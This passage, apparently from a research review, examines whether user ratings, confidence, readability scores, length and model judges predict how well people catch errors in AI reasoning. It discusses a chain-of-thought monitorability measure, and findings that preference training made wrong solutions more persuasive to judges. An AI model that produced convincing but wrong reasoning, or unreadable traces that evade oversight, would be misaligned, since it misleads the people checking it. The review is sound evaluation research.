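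Chen and colleagues asked 16 people to try ReasonDiag, a tool that marks suspected errors in a reasoning trace, on two traces. They relied on ratings and interviews to evaluate it. On average, participants rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 for helping them locate faulty steps and 6.00 for helping them judge correctness, but these scores don't measure how many faults they found. In a separate test on 13 traces, human annotators judged only about 31% of the sentences the tool flagged to be errors. At that rate, a user who believed every flag would have been wrong about most of them and could still have rated the tool highly.

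To find out whether ratings predict accuracy, researchers need both measurements, preferably from the same people.

### Preference and performance in six formats

Lim and colleagues collected ratings and preferences from 50 students. They had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, logic and factual problems in six formats, and kept only the problems it got right in all six. In the plain format, the model thinks step by step. In Plan-and-Solve, it writes a plan and then carries it out. In Least-to-Most, it answers a series of smaller questions, and in Buffer of Thoughts, it adapts a general template from a store of earlier solutions. In self-consistency, it generates several solutions and takes the majority answer. For the direct format, the researchers asked for an answer without asking for reasoning.

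Each student worked on three problems and saw all six versions of each. On one problem, some versions contained an inserted error, and the student had to identify the faulty step or answer "no error" or "I cannot determine". On another, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they would rely on the reasoning and how easy it was to understand. At the end, they chose the format they found most helpful for evaluating AI outputs.

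| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms | Faulty step named | Reliance | Ease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-and-Solve | 13 of 50 (26%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 3.88 | 3.62 |
| Plain step-by-step | 11 of 50 (22%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 4.04 | 4.12 |
| Least-to-Most | 11 of 50 (22%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 3.52 | 3.28 |
| Buffer of Thoughts | 7 of 50 (14%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 3.54 | 3.08 |
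| Direct answer | 3 of 50 (6%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3.32 | 3.66 |
| Self-consistency | 0 of 50 (0%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 3.37 | 3.61 |

The remaining five students saw no difference or weren't sure. Lim and colleagues conclude that students' preferences did not match their performance. Plan-and-Solve was the most popular format, but its false alarm rate was more than twice that of plain step-by-step text, and students were much worse at naming its faulty step.

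The counts support only part of this conclusion. Plan-and-Solve won by two votes, so the students barely preferred it. Five students gave false alarms with Plan-and-Solve and two with the plain format. If we treat the judgements as independent, chance would produce a gap in rates at least that large about 42% of the time. The gap between the plain format and Least-to-Most, which had the highest rate, could also easily be chance (p ≈ .24). Some of these students may not have thought they saw an error, because the team counted "I cannot determine" as a false alarm.

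The difference in localisation is harder to dismiss (p is about .004 on the same assumption). The percentages leave out students who reported no error or could not determine where it was. Among all students who saw a flawed solution, 21 of 24 (88%) named the faulty step in the plain format and 12 of 24 (50%) in Plan-and-Solve. But each of these formats had only six flawed solutions, so one or two confusing ones could explain much of the gap. None of the 12 students who found the faulty step in Plan-and-Solve chose the error type the researchers had recorded, compared with 10 of 21 for the plain format. The errors in Plan-and-Solve may have been unusual, or students may have understood them differently from the researchers.

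#### Finding errors by comparison

The students could also catch errors without checking any reasoning. They saw six versions of the same problem, only some with an error, so a version that disagreed with the rest would stand out. When students named a faulty step, they said in at least 90% of cases that the error affected the final answer, which would make the disagreement easy to see. This may be why they noticed 92 to 96% of the flawed solutions in every format. Someone who gets only one solution from a model can't make this comparison.

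The team shuffled the order of the formats, so each format benefited about equally from students comparing versions of the same solution. But these comparisons may also have hidden real differences between the formats, because one that makes errors hard to notice would still score well if students had already read a clearer version.

#### Some ratings did better than others

Readers rated plain step-by-step text highest for both ease and reliance, and it also performed best, with the fewest false alarms and the best localisation.

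When asked two specific questions at the end of the study, students also mostly chose the plain format and Least-to-Most, the two formats on which they had located errors best. Asked which format made incorrect steps easiest to detect, 16 students chose the plain format, 9 chose Least-to-Most and 6 chose Plan-and-Solve. Asked which made it easiest to identify where the reasoning went wrong, 13 chose Least-to-Most, 10 the plain format and 5 Plan-and-Solve. The students had already done the error-finding task, so they may have been remembering where they succeeded.

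None of the ratings ranked the six formats in the same order as localisation accuracy. Plan-and-Solve came second for reliance but fifth for localisation, and Least-to-Most came fifth for ease but second for localisation. By our calculation, the rank correlation with localisation is 0.49 for ease, 0.14 for reliance and 0.06 for overall preference. With only six formats, a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so we can't tell from this study which of these ratings is the best proxy. The students also looked for errors in one problem and rated ease and reliance for another.

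### Preferences can change with the task

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) found a clearer mismatch. Participants looked at 24 photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal's nutrients. The AI was wrong a quarter of the time. It explained half of its judgements by showing four similar meals and the other half by listing the ingredients it had recognised.

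In one experiment, 183 people predicted what an AI would decide, a task researchers often use as a substitute for a real decision. Most participants (62%) preferred the explanations that showed similar meals, and they also trusted the AI more when it gave them.

In the other experiment, people saw the AI's recommendation and decided for themselves. Of the 65 who also saw explanations, 63% preferred the ingredient lists, and the group trusted the AI more when it gave lists. But when the AI was wrong, they chose the correct one of two possible answers only 48% of the time with the lists, compared with 63% with the similar meals (p = .01). Their accuracy didn't differ significantly when the AI was right, or overall. A team that measured only preference or overall accuracy would have missed the difference in how well people caught the AI's errors.

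Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. They suspect that people who have to predict the AI's decision must study the explanations, so they prefer the ones that take less thought. People making their own decision can skip a demanding explanation and follow the recommendation. In a small follow-up, 11 people made their own decisions while thinking aloud, and 8 preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the prediction task. Thinking aloud may have made them pay more attention to the explanations.

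These experiments used photographs and short lists, so the effects may differ in size for worked solutions. But studies of model reasoning also make people pay attention by telling them to look for a faulty step, so their participants may prefer a different format than ordinary users do.

### A format that felt easier to check

In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) measured ratings and performance in an experiment with 80 people. The paper's new format divides a solution into steps, each of which restates the information a reader needs to check it. Readers can click on a step to highlight the earlier ones it depends on, much as in the interactive displays that Zhou and colleagues tested.

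Participants saw either this format or ordinary step-by-step text. Each person judged four solutions to grade-school maths problems, two correct and two with errors the model had made itself. When participants thought a solution was wrong, they gave feedback and the model tried again.

| Measure | New format | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (out of 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (out of 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
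| Trust (out of 7) | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| Correct verdicts | 62% | 68% |
| Wrong answers put right after feedback | 36% | 60% |

People rated the new format as significantly easier and more useful, but their verdicts and corrections were worse on average, though not significantly. The published standard errors give a rough 95% interval for the difference in correct verdicts, from 17 points worse to 5 points better. We therefore can't conclude that the format did harm, but a large benefit is unlikely.

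The correction figures cover only people who recognised at least one wrong solution, which was 13 of 37 with the new format and 24 of 43 with ordinary text. Nearly two-thirds of the people who used the new format caught neither of their two wrong solutions. The difference between the formats could also be due to chance (p is about .07). Schröppel suggests that length may have offset the new format's benefits, since its solutions were about three times as long as ordinary text.

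The evidence that people rated the format more highly is not strong either. Schröppel used one-sided tests, which can detect only an improvement, for the ratings and two-sided tests for performance. With a two-sided test, the difference in usefulness ratings would probably not have been significant.

### Ratings of traces and their value for training

Ratings can also fail to predict how useful a trace is to another model. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked 100 people to rate reasoning about simple factual questions, such as which employer someone worked for during a certain period. Each person saw one of four kinds of text: raw traces from DeepSeek R1, summaries of those traces, explanations written afterwards, or short traces that a program had assembled from the relevant facts. The team showed each person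 only one kind so that they wouldn't compare them, according to its companion paper, *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025).

The raw traces scored lowest, at 3.3 to 3.5 out of 5, on questions about how predictable, understandable and complete the reasoning was. The summaries scored 4.2 to 4.6 and the program's traces 4.6 to 4.9. The team then trained four small models on each kind of text. Three of the four were most accurate when trained on the raw traces.

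This shows that a trace can be good training material even if people find it hard to follow. Bhambri and colleagues didn't ask anyone to judge whether an answer was correct, so their study doesn't show whether people check such traces badly. Palod and colleagues did ask, and readers of their raw traces told right answers from wrong ones at least as well as readers of their summaries. The two studies used different questions, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no sign that people check answers better with the summaries, even though they rate the summaries much higher.

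### Does confidence track accuracy?

Researchers can also ask raters how confident they are in each verdict. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) distinguishes metacognitive sensitivity from metacognitive calibration. Sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates their correct responses from their incorrect ones, and calibration is how closely their confidence matches their accuracy. A rater who is 60% confident whenever they are right and 55% confident whenever they are wrong has perfect sensitivity but poor calibration.

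People tend to be somewhat more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), participants took a short test and stated their confidence in each answer. The paper measures this sensitivity with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 means confidence was no better than a guess at which answers were right, and the average was between 0.70 and 0.75 in the groups with published figures. These averages leave out everyone who got all the answers right or all of them wrong, because the AUC needs at least one of each.

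People are worse at judging how well they have understood a text. *Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval* reports that the correlation between readers' judgements of their understanding and their test results averages about 0.25 to 0.27. The usual measure, gamma, compares pairs of texts. A gamma of 0.26 means that, ignoring ties, readers did better on the text they thought they had understood better in 63% of pairs.

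Explanations from a model can make people too confident in its answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read explanations by models that are now several generations old and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Their estimates tended to be too high. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to reflect how certain the model was improved people's calibration and their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

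Confidence and accuracy can also rise together. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions with and without a model's explanations. With them, accuracy rose by 29% and confidence by 25%. If most explanations in a study are right, readers who simply believe them will become more accurate and more confident. Researchers need to include wrong explanations as well to find out whether confidence is a good proxy for accuracy.

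Readers may be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, yet their confidence may still mislead a team about which format is better. Suppose readers judge 75% of solutions correctly in both a short format and a long one. With the short format, they are 70% confident when they are right and 50% when they are wrong. The long format looks more thorough, so both figures are 20 points higher. Confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones equally well in each format, but average confidence is 65% for the short format and 85% for the long one. A team that chose by confidence would pick the long format, although readers are no more accurate with it. Within either format, the team could still use low confidence to decide which verdicts need a second reader.

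## Do readability formulas or text length predict whether readers find errors?

A computer can calculate a readability score or a word count from the text alone, so a team could score every solution a model writes with almost no effort and without collecting readers' ratings. Either number would be a convenient proxy if it predicted whether readers catch mistakes.

The two best-known readability formulas both use words per sentence (the number of words in a text divided by the number of sentences) and syllables per word (the number of syllables divided by the number of words):

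> Flesch Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)
>
> Flesch-Kincaid grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Reading Ease runs from about 0 to 100, and higher scores mean easier text. Flesch-Kincaid gives an American school grade, so lower scores mean easier text.

Suppose a model writes this solution:

> Maya buys three packets of pencils. Each packet holds three pencils, so she has nine. She gives one to her sister. That leaves eight.

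The text has 24 words, 4 sentences and 30 syllables, an average of 6 words per sentence and 1.25 syllables per word. Its Reading Ease score is 206.835 − 6.09 − 105.75 = 95.0, which is "very easy" on Flesch's scale. Its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 2.34 + 14.75 − 15.59 = 1.5, about the middle of first grade.

If we change "nine" to "five", the solution is wrong but both scores stay the same. They also stay the same if we carry the error through and change "eight" to "four". The formulas depend only on counts of sentences, words and syllables, so they can't show whether a step is valid.

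Readability scores could still be useful proxies for verification accuracy, which depends on what readers notice. Easier sentences might leave readers more attention for the arithmetic. If so, people would catch the wrong "five" more often in a plainly written solution than in a convoluted one, and the scores would predict which solutions people check well.

### The readers and texts behind the formulas

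Flesch published the Reading Ease formula in *A new readability yardstick* (1948). *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric* (Tanprasert and Kauchak, 2021) traces it to the McCall-Crabbs lessons, 376 passages for children in grades 3 to 7, each with eight comprehension questions. Flesch wanted to predict the grade at which children could answer at least 75% of the questions on a passage. According to *The Principles of Readability* (DuBay, 2004), Reading Ease has a correlation of 0.70 with the 1925 edition of the lessons and 0.64 with the 1950 edition, so it accounts for 41 to 49% of the variation in difficulty.

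The Flesch-Kincaid formula comes from the US Navy. In *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975) gave 531 enlisted personnel a standard reading test and tested them on 18 passages from training manuals with every fifth word removed. Participants had to fill in the exact missing words, a procedure called a cloze test. A passage counted as tenth-grade, for example, if half the people who read at that level could restore at least 35% of its missing words. Kincaid and colleagues then chose the formula's weights to best predict these grades.

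Even so, by our calculation from the published grades, the formula was wrong by 2.1 grades on average, and by more than three grades for five of the 18 passages. The passage about rope came out at grade 16.1 in the tests, but the formula puts it at 11.8. Because the formula's weights were fitted to these passages, we expect larger errors on new ones. The pencil solution's grade of 1.5 is also well below those of the Navy passages, which ranged from 5.5 to 16.3.

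No participants in this research had to judge whether a text was correct. A cloze test can even penalise people who understand a flawed solution. If the text reads "Each packet holds three pencils, so she has ___", someone who has done the arithmetic will write "nine" but will lose the mark if the model wrote "five".

Worked solutions also contain equations, so a program that calculates readability has to decide how many words and syllables are in "3 × 3 = 9" and where the sentences end in a column of algebra. *Conceptual and Empirical Bases of Readability Formulas* (Anderson and Davison, 1986) reports that readability researchers warned against using the formulas to assess mathematics.

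### How well do the scores predict comprehension?

In 1976, the readability researcher George Klare reviewed 65 studies that compared formula scores with readers' performance. *Why Readability Formulas Fail* (Bruce, Rubin and Starr, 1981) reports that 39 of them found that people did better on texts the formulas rated as easier. Only half of the studies that measured comprehension rather than reading speed found this, and journals are more likely to publish positive results.

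Bruce and colleagues also cite a 1957 study in which 171 naval cadets rated how understandable nine sets of instructions were. Their ratings had a correlation of −0.65 with Reading Ease scores, so the cadets tended to rate instructions as less understandable when the formula scored them as easier. With only nine texts, the correlation could be due to chance, and ratings are a doubtful measure of understanding.

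The highest correlations come from studies that compare very different texts. In one study from 1966, features of the text accounted for 80 to 85% of the variation in students' results. When other researchers repeated it with only seventh-grade students and texts suited to them, the figure was 20 to 40%. Anderson and Davison point out that teachers usually choose among similar texts, so the lower figure is more relevant to them. It is also more relevant to a developer who compares several versions of a model on the same problems.

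These figures also describe averages over groups of readers. Anderson and Davison suspected that even the best formulas would explain only about 10% of the variation in individual readers' scores, though nobody had done that analysis.

### Does improving the score make a text easier?

Duffy and U'Ren (1982), in *The Role of Word Difficulty and Sentence Length in Text Comprehension*, rewrote eight passages from a reading test. They replaced the harder words, simplified the sentences, or did both. Doing both lowered the average Flesch-Kincaid grade from 11.5 to 5.5. Across four experiments, 1,169 Navy recruits each read one version of the passages.

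In the first experiment, recruits saw the questions before they read each passage. Simpler words raised the share of correct answers from 60.0% to 63.3%, but simpler sentences did not help. The second experiment allowed much less time, and simpler words raised the weakest readers' scores from 26.0% to 30.7%. In the third, a cloze test, recruits scored only 1.5 percentage points higher on the fully simplified passages than on the originals, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

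Only the fourth experiment found a difference that Duffy and U'Ren considered large enough to matter in practice. Recruits read each passage without knowing the questions and then answered from memory. Simpler words improved the weaker readers' performance by 13%, although changing the words lowered the Flesch-Kincaid grade much less than changing the sentences.

Checking a solution is most like the second experiment, because the text stays in view. That suggests simpler wording would help little. But Duffy and U'Ren also thought that simplification should help when readers have to draw inferences. Checking whether one step follows from another requires inference, so their experiments don't rule out that simpler wording helps readers find errors.

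The formula did rank the original passages fairly well. Recruits got fewer answers right on passages with a higher grade level, with correlations of −0.70 in the first experiment and −0.57 in the fourth. These are rough estimates because there were only eight passages. Duffy and U'Ren suggest that a conscientious writer uses simple words and sentences, and also organises the text well and gives examples. So a good score may be a sign of clear writing, even if improving the score doesn't make the writing clearer.

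#### Splitting sentences

Shortening sentences can also remove information that readers need. Bruce and colleagues cite a schoolbook sentence about a tree that heals its wounds by growing new bark. An adapted version splits this into two sentences, the first about the tree healing its wounds and the second about it growing new bark. The readability score improves, but readers have to infer that the bark is how the tree heals.

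A similar edit to the pencil solution gives "Each packet holds three pencils. She has nine." The Flesch-Kincaid grade falls from 1.5 to 1.1, but the edit removes the word "so", which showed where the nine came from. Readers have to know which earlier statements a step relies on before they can check it.

Tanprasert and Kauchak show how much such edits can change the score. They took the output of five systems that rewrite news sentences in simpler language and deliberately damaged it. Before the damage, the output of one system, Dress-Ls, had a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 5.02.

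| Edit to the output of Dress-Ls | Flesch-Kincaid grade |
|---|---|
| None | 5.02 |
| A full stop at a random place in 10% of sentences | 4.54 |
| A full stop at a random place in every sentence | 1.42 |
| The same, and "the" in place of each sentence's longest word | 0.16 |

Adding full stops to a tenth of the sentences was enough to give Dress-Ls the best grade of the five systems. SARI, a score that compares the output with human-written simplifications, hardly changed, so it would not have revealed the added full stops.

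Developers could get the same effect without meaning to. A model that often splits sentences will score better whether or not its text is clearer, so a team that selects or trains models on the score will favour splitting sentences. Kincaid and colleagues noted in 1975 how easily a writer can cut sentences in two, but they kept sentence length in the formula because it improved the predictions. Flesch-Kincaid is still common in research on simplification, though *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025) advises caution.

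#### The defenders' reply

Defenders say the formulas were meant to sort existing texts by difficulty, not to guide writing. DuBay quotes Klare's advice to treat the scores as rough guides, and notes that researchers have always told people to consider content and organisation as well. Klare also warned writers not to "write to the formula" by choosing a short word only because it is short.

Duffy and U'Ren's correlations for the original passages support this defence. But Flesch went beyond that purpose in *How to Write Plain English*, where he told writers they needed a formula as a yardstick to check their progress. And Duffy and U'Ren did not write to the formula. They followed ordinary advice to use familiar words and simple sentences, which improved the score a great deal but comprehension very little.

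A developer could respect the original purpose of readability scores by using them only to sort solutions, never to select or train models. The scores would then have to predict whether readers catch errors, which is different from whether they understand the text, because a reader can understand what a solution claims without checking whether it is true. We know of no study that tests whether readability scores or comprehension test results predict how often people catch errors in a model's reasoning.

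### Does length predict error detection?

There is some direct evidence on length. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, a small study published in March 2026, 24 people judged whether 15 responses by GPT-5 to questions from a critical thinking test were correct. Most of the participants were professionals in fields such as finance and health care. One question, for example, was whether a statement about free speech depended on a certain assumption. Each response gave a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion.

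Eight responses were correct. In the other seven, the researchers had changed the conclusion and left the analysis intact. The responses ranged from 42 to 150 words, and the team divided them into a short, a medium and a long third. These are the study's estimates of how often people judged each kind correctly, with 95% confidence intervals:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong responses | 24.5% (12.7–42.2) | 54.2% (36.2–71.3) | 30.7% (16.9–49.1) |
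| Correct responses | 71.5% (53.3–84.7) | 81.1% (72.2–87.6) | 79.5% (54.2–92.7) |

The false acceptance rate was therefore about 76% for short responses, 46% for medium ones and 69% for long ones. Balanced accuracy was 48%, 68% and 55% respectively, so people did no better than chance on the short responses. The paper suggests that medium length may be a "sweet spot".

The evidence for this is weak. The three length groups contained only seven wrong responses in total, so one unusually easy or hard question could produce the whole pattern. Each question also had only one response, so the groups differ in their questions as well as their length. The statistical model accounted for differences in difficulty between questions, but it can't do this reliably with so few questions, and it didn't account for some participants being better judges than others. By a rough calculation from the intervals,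 the difference between medium and short wrong responses is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ .02), but the difference between medium and long ones could be (p ≈ .07).

The inserted errors were also unusual in that the conclusion contradicted the analysis. A reader could catch the error by comparing the two, without checking any of the reasoning, and some participants noticed the switch at the end. Length might matter differently for errors within a step, or in reasoning traces, which can be hundreds of times longer than these responses.

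The studies by Palod and colleagues, Schröppel, and Kirchner and colleagues don't settle whether longer text helps or hurts, because the texts they compared differed in more than length. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raise confidence, which is a reason to suspect that length affects trust more than it affects accuracy.

A word count gives a rough estimate of how long a text takes to read. At 400 words a minute, reading a 20,000-word trace takes 50 minutes, without any checking. A team can use this estimate to rule out texts that are too long for the time readers have, but it can't assume that readers will catch more errors in the shorter ones.

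## Can another model stand in for the human rater?

Unlike a readability formula, a language model can follow an argument, so researchers often use one as a model judge in place of a human rater. Model judges do three different jobs. A judge can assess whether a solution is correct, to predict what a person would decide. It can grade how easy the text looks to follow. Or it can try to use the text, as when a small model reads the minibus solution and has to work out how many minibuses the group needs. A judge that does one of these jobs well may do another badly, so researchers need to compare it with people on each one.

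### Predicting a person's verdict

Zhu and colleagues relied almost entirely on model judges to compute v_bal, their measure of whether a justification helps a rater judge an answer. They ran a human study to check those judges. The study used 40 answers to competition maths problems, half of them wrong. Nineteen undergraduates who had passed a screening test each judged eight answers alone and eight with the model's solution, with up to four minutes for each. Three small models (GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) judged all 40 answers, either immediately or after reasoning of their own.

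Two people who toss coins will agree half the time, so the study measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance:

> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each kept their number of "correct" verdicts but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two raters each accept half the answers, chance agreement is 50%, so if they agree on 75% of the answers, kappa is (0.75 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.5.

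The last column of this table is our own calculation, explained below.

| What the judge did | Model accuracy | Human accuracy | Kappa | Kappa if mistakes were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the answer only, immediate verdict | 55.0% | 83.6% | 0.065 | 0.07 |
| Saw the answer only, reasoned first | 85.0% | 83.6% | 0.481 | 0.47 |
| Saw the solution too, immediate verdict | 84.8% | 80.9% | 0.501 | 0.43 |
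| Saw the solution too, reasoned first | 90.8% | 80.9% | 0.488 | 0.50 |

Zhu and colleagues describe the agreement as high, but a kappa of 0.5 is "moderate" on a widely used scale. It means that a judge and a student disagree about roughly one answer in four. The paper doesn't report how well the students agreed with one another, so we can't tell whether a better judge could have scored much higher.

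Kappa also rewards a judge for being right, whether or not it makes the mistakes people make. Suppose half the answers are wrong, and two raters with accuracies a and b are each as accurate on right answers as on wrong ones. If their mistakes are unrelated:

> kappa = (2a − 1) × (2b − 1)

This gives the last column, which is close to the kappas in the study. Only the immediate verdict with the solution had a noticeably higher kappa than the formula predicts, and with fewer than 300 human verdicts in total, that could be chance. The students and the models may have agreed only because both were usually right. By the same formula, a program that looked up the answer key would have a kappa of 0.62 with students who saw the solutions, higher than any of the model judges. But it would reject every wrong answer, so it couldn't show which wrong answers people accept.

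#### Choosing the best-matching set-up

Based on these results, Zhu and colleagues had the judges in the rest of the paper reason first when they saw only the answer and respond immediately when they also saw the solution. Picking the higher of two kappas tends to overstate agreement, because the difference may be due to chance in those 40 answers. When judges saw the solution, the two options had nearly equal kappas (0.501 and 0.488), and for GPT-4.1-mini the order was reversed (0.438 and 0.501). The overstatement is probably small, but the team didn't test its choice on new answers or new students.

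The gap is large without the solution, but much of it comes from how the team selected the answers. The team used the models' immediate verdicts to fill the four cells of v_bal with ten answers each. Two of the cells contain only answers for which the immediate verdict was wrong, so this set-up was bound to do badly on these 40 answers.

The choice determines whether seeing the solution seems to help the judges. If they respond immediately both with and without the solution, seeing it raises their accuracy by 30 points. If they reason in both cases, the gain is 6 points. With the combination Zhu and colleagues chose, accuracy hardly changes. The students did 2.7 points worse with the solution, a difference that could easily be chance. The chosen combination matches their result best because the team selected it to do so.

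### Does verifiability rise with accuracy?

Zhu and colleagues then applied the judges to seven models and five question sets, three of them factual, although the human study had covered only maths. They report that more accurate models tend to have lower v_bal. On grade-school maths, Llama 3.1 8B was right 78% of the time and had a v_bal of 0.80, while DeepSeek-V3 was right 96% of the time and had a v_bal of 0.57.

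But DeepSeek-V3 got only about eight of the 200 questions wrong, and half of its score depends on those eight. Those wrong answers may be unusually hard to judge, and some may be mistakes in the answer key. The smaller model also got easier questions wrong, where errors may be simpler to spot. A fair comparison would need wrong answers of similar difficulty from both models. Competition maths is an exception. Llama 4 Maverick was right 90% of the time there and had the highest v_bal of the seven models, 0.83.

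Zhu and colleagues also followed two small models, Tulu 3.1 and OLMo 2, through training. One stage was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the answer in each pair that a person or another model preferred. On grade-school maths, Tulu's accuracy rose from 66% to 82% at this stage. But of the wrong answers that had looked right without the solution, the judges caught 60%, down from 72%. They suggest that preference training made wrong solutions more fluent and so more convincing.

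We shouldn't rely on that one figure. The paper scores the finished Tulu model on the same benchmark in three separate experiments, and the judges caught 66%, 51% and 42% of these wrong answers. The fall after preference training is smaller than the variation between these experiments.

The wider pattern in the paper's results, across both models and four sets of questions, is more convincing. In all eight comparisons, after preference training, the judges accepted more of the answers that had looked wrong without the solution, both the right ones and the wrong ones. In signal detection terms, this looks like a shift in the criterion, with solutions becoming more persuasive whether or not they were right. v_bal fell in the two grade-school maths comparisons and rose in the other six.

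From the first version in training to the last, v_bal rose in all eight comparisons, by 0.05 to 0.13. Zhu and colleagues say it changed little, which is fair only in comparison with the much larger gains in accuracy. Their best method for maths raised v_bal by 0.02 to 0.08. In this method, a model compares a solution with other attempts at the same problem and rewrites it to point out doubtful steps. No people judged the rewritten solutions.

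Rewriting solutions as numbered steps, without adding information, lowered v_bal on grade-school maths for all three models tested. Layout may still matter to people. Zhou and colleagues' interactive displays helped people find errors, but a judge that receives only plain text can't test displays like these.

### Agreeing on the answer but not on the reason

A model judge may agree with people about whether an answer is right but disagree about what went wrong. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, tested this with 179 reasoning traces in eleven languages, which several models had written for translated maths word problems. Claude Sonnet 5 and a native speaker of each language judged whether the final answer was right. If it was wrong, they also judged whether the model that wrote the trace had noticed a necessary part of the problem and then dropped or misused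 it.

Kappa between Claude and the native speakers was 0.932 for the answer. This was an easy test, because the raters had the reference answer and mostly needed to compare two numbers. For the reason, kappa was only 0.093. Of the 142 traces that the native speakers had marked wrong, Claude found the flaw in 94 and the native speakers in 52. They agreed on 50.7% of these 142 traces, compared with the 45.7% expected by chance.

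The problem lay with the model judge, not with a category too vague for people to apply consistently. Beesetty had a second native speaker of each language judge the same 142 traces. On the 121 for which both people gave a clear verdict, they agreed well (kappa 0.659).

Most of the disagreement between Claude and the people came from the prompt. Claude's original instructions defined the flaw more broadly than the people's, and told it to look for evidence of several kinds of flaw in every trace. When Beesetty gave the same model the people's instructions word for word, its kappa with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636 on the 106 traces where both gave a clear verdict. A low kappa can therefore reflect the instructions rather than the model's ability. However, the sample is small, and Beesetty reviewed the Telugu traces himself in the first round.

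Some of the disagreement came from faulty questions. In one problem, puppies counted towards the answer only if they had spots, but the Bengali and Chinese translations didn't say that 702 of the puppies had spots. Models that answered the question as written got an answer that didn't match the answer key. On the 32 traces for two versions of this problem, Claude reported the flaw 27 times, while the two groups of people reported it 4 and 8 times. A team that used only the model judge would have blamed the models for a translation error.

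#### Agreement between judges

A second model judge might not have revealed the problem. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, using Claude's original instructions, had a kappa of 0.333 with Claude but less than 0.1 with either group of people. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found a similar pattern when three models and three people graded legal reasoning about human rights cases. The models agreed with each other more than the people did on how comprehensive the reasoning was, with an alpha (a measure similar to kappa) of 0.41 compared with 0.09. Each model's scores correlated only weakly with the people's average, between 0.16 and 0.33. But when people agree so little, their average is a poor standard, and even a good judge would struggle to match it.

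Models may agree because they make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined how three language models had judged 84 items that one automatic judge had confidently gotten wrong. The language models repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. Human raters had disagreed about many of these items, so not all of the "errors" are clear mistakes. Still, agreement among three model judges is weaker evidence than agreement among three people who judge independently.

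### Grading how legible a trace looks

A model judge can also grade the text itself. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to score each reasoning trace from 0 to 4 on legibility and from 0 to 4 on coverage. Legibility is whether a person could follow the reasoning unaided, in the language of the question. Coverage is whether the trace contains all the reasoning needed to reach the final answer.

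The prompt for the judge includes worked examples about a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4. All of these traces come with the correct final answer, 5:

| Trace | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Full calculation from the Pythagorean theorem | 4 | 4 |
| Full explanation in German, for a question in English | 0 | 4 |
| Only the last step, √25 = 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Full calculation, then a "correction" to 2.92 using an invented law | 4 | 4 |

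The last trace gets full marks even though it ends by rejecting the correct calculation in favor of a wrong one, because neither score is defined to measure whether the reasoning is correct. Length doesn't lower a trace's scores as long as a reader can still follow it. Emmons and colleagues grade only traces that led to a right answer, so that a model's lack of ability doesn't affect the scores. The scores therefore can't show whether a reader would notice that an answer is wrong.

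The team checked the judge in two stages. They first took one good trace, about balancing a chemical equation, and damaged it by hand, either replacing explanations with flowery language and then gibberish, or deleting more and more of the steps. They revised the judge's prompt until it gave the scores they expected on these examples, so the examples can't also validate the measure. They then damaged a larger set of traces automatically, for example by encoding the text, translating it into an invented language or removing paragraphs. Legibility scores fell to between 0 and 50% of the maximum when the damage made the text hard to read, and coverage scores fell when steps were missing.

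These checks show that the judge detects severe damage. But Emmons and colleagues never had people try to tell right answers from wrong ones or find a faulty step, so we don't know whether people verify higher-scoring traces more accurately.

Current models also score too close to the maximum to compare easily. On difficult questions, the five models tested averaged 97 to 100% for legibility and 95 to 99% for coverage. DeepSeek R1 scored 99% for legibility, but Bhambri and colleagues' participants gave its traces the lowest ratings. In Palod and colleagues' study, people who read its traces accepted over half of the wrong answers. These studies used different questions, but they suggest that a trace can score almost perfectly and still be hard for people to check.

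A capable judge may also fill in a missing step without noticing the gap, where a person would get stuck. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's ability affects which steps it expects a trace to spell out. They present the scores as an early warning that a model's reasoning is becoming unreadable or incomplete. The checks support that use better than they support ranking models by how easily people can verify their reasoning.

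### Testing whether a weaker model can use the reasoning

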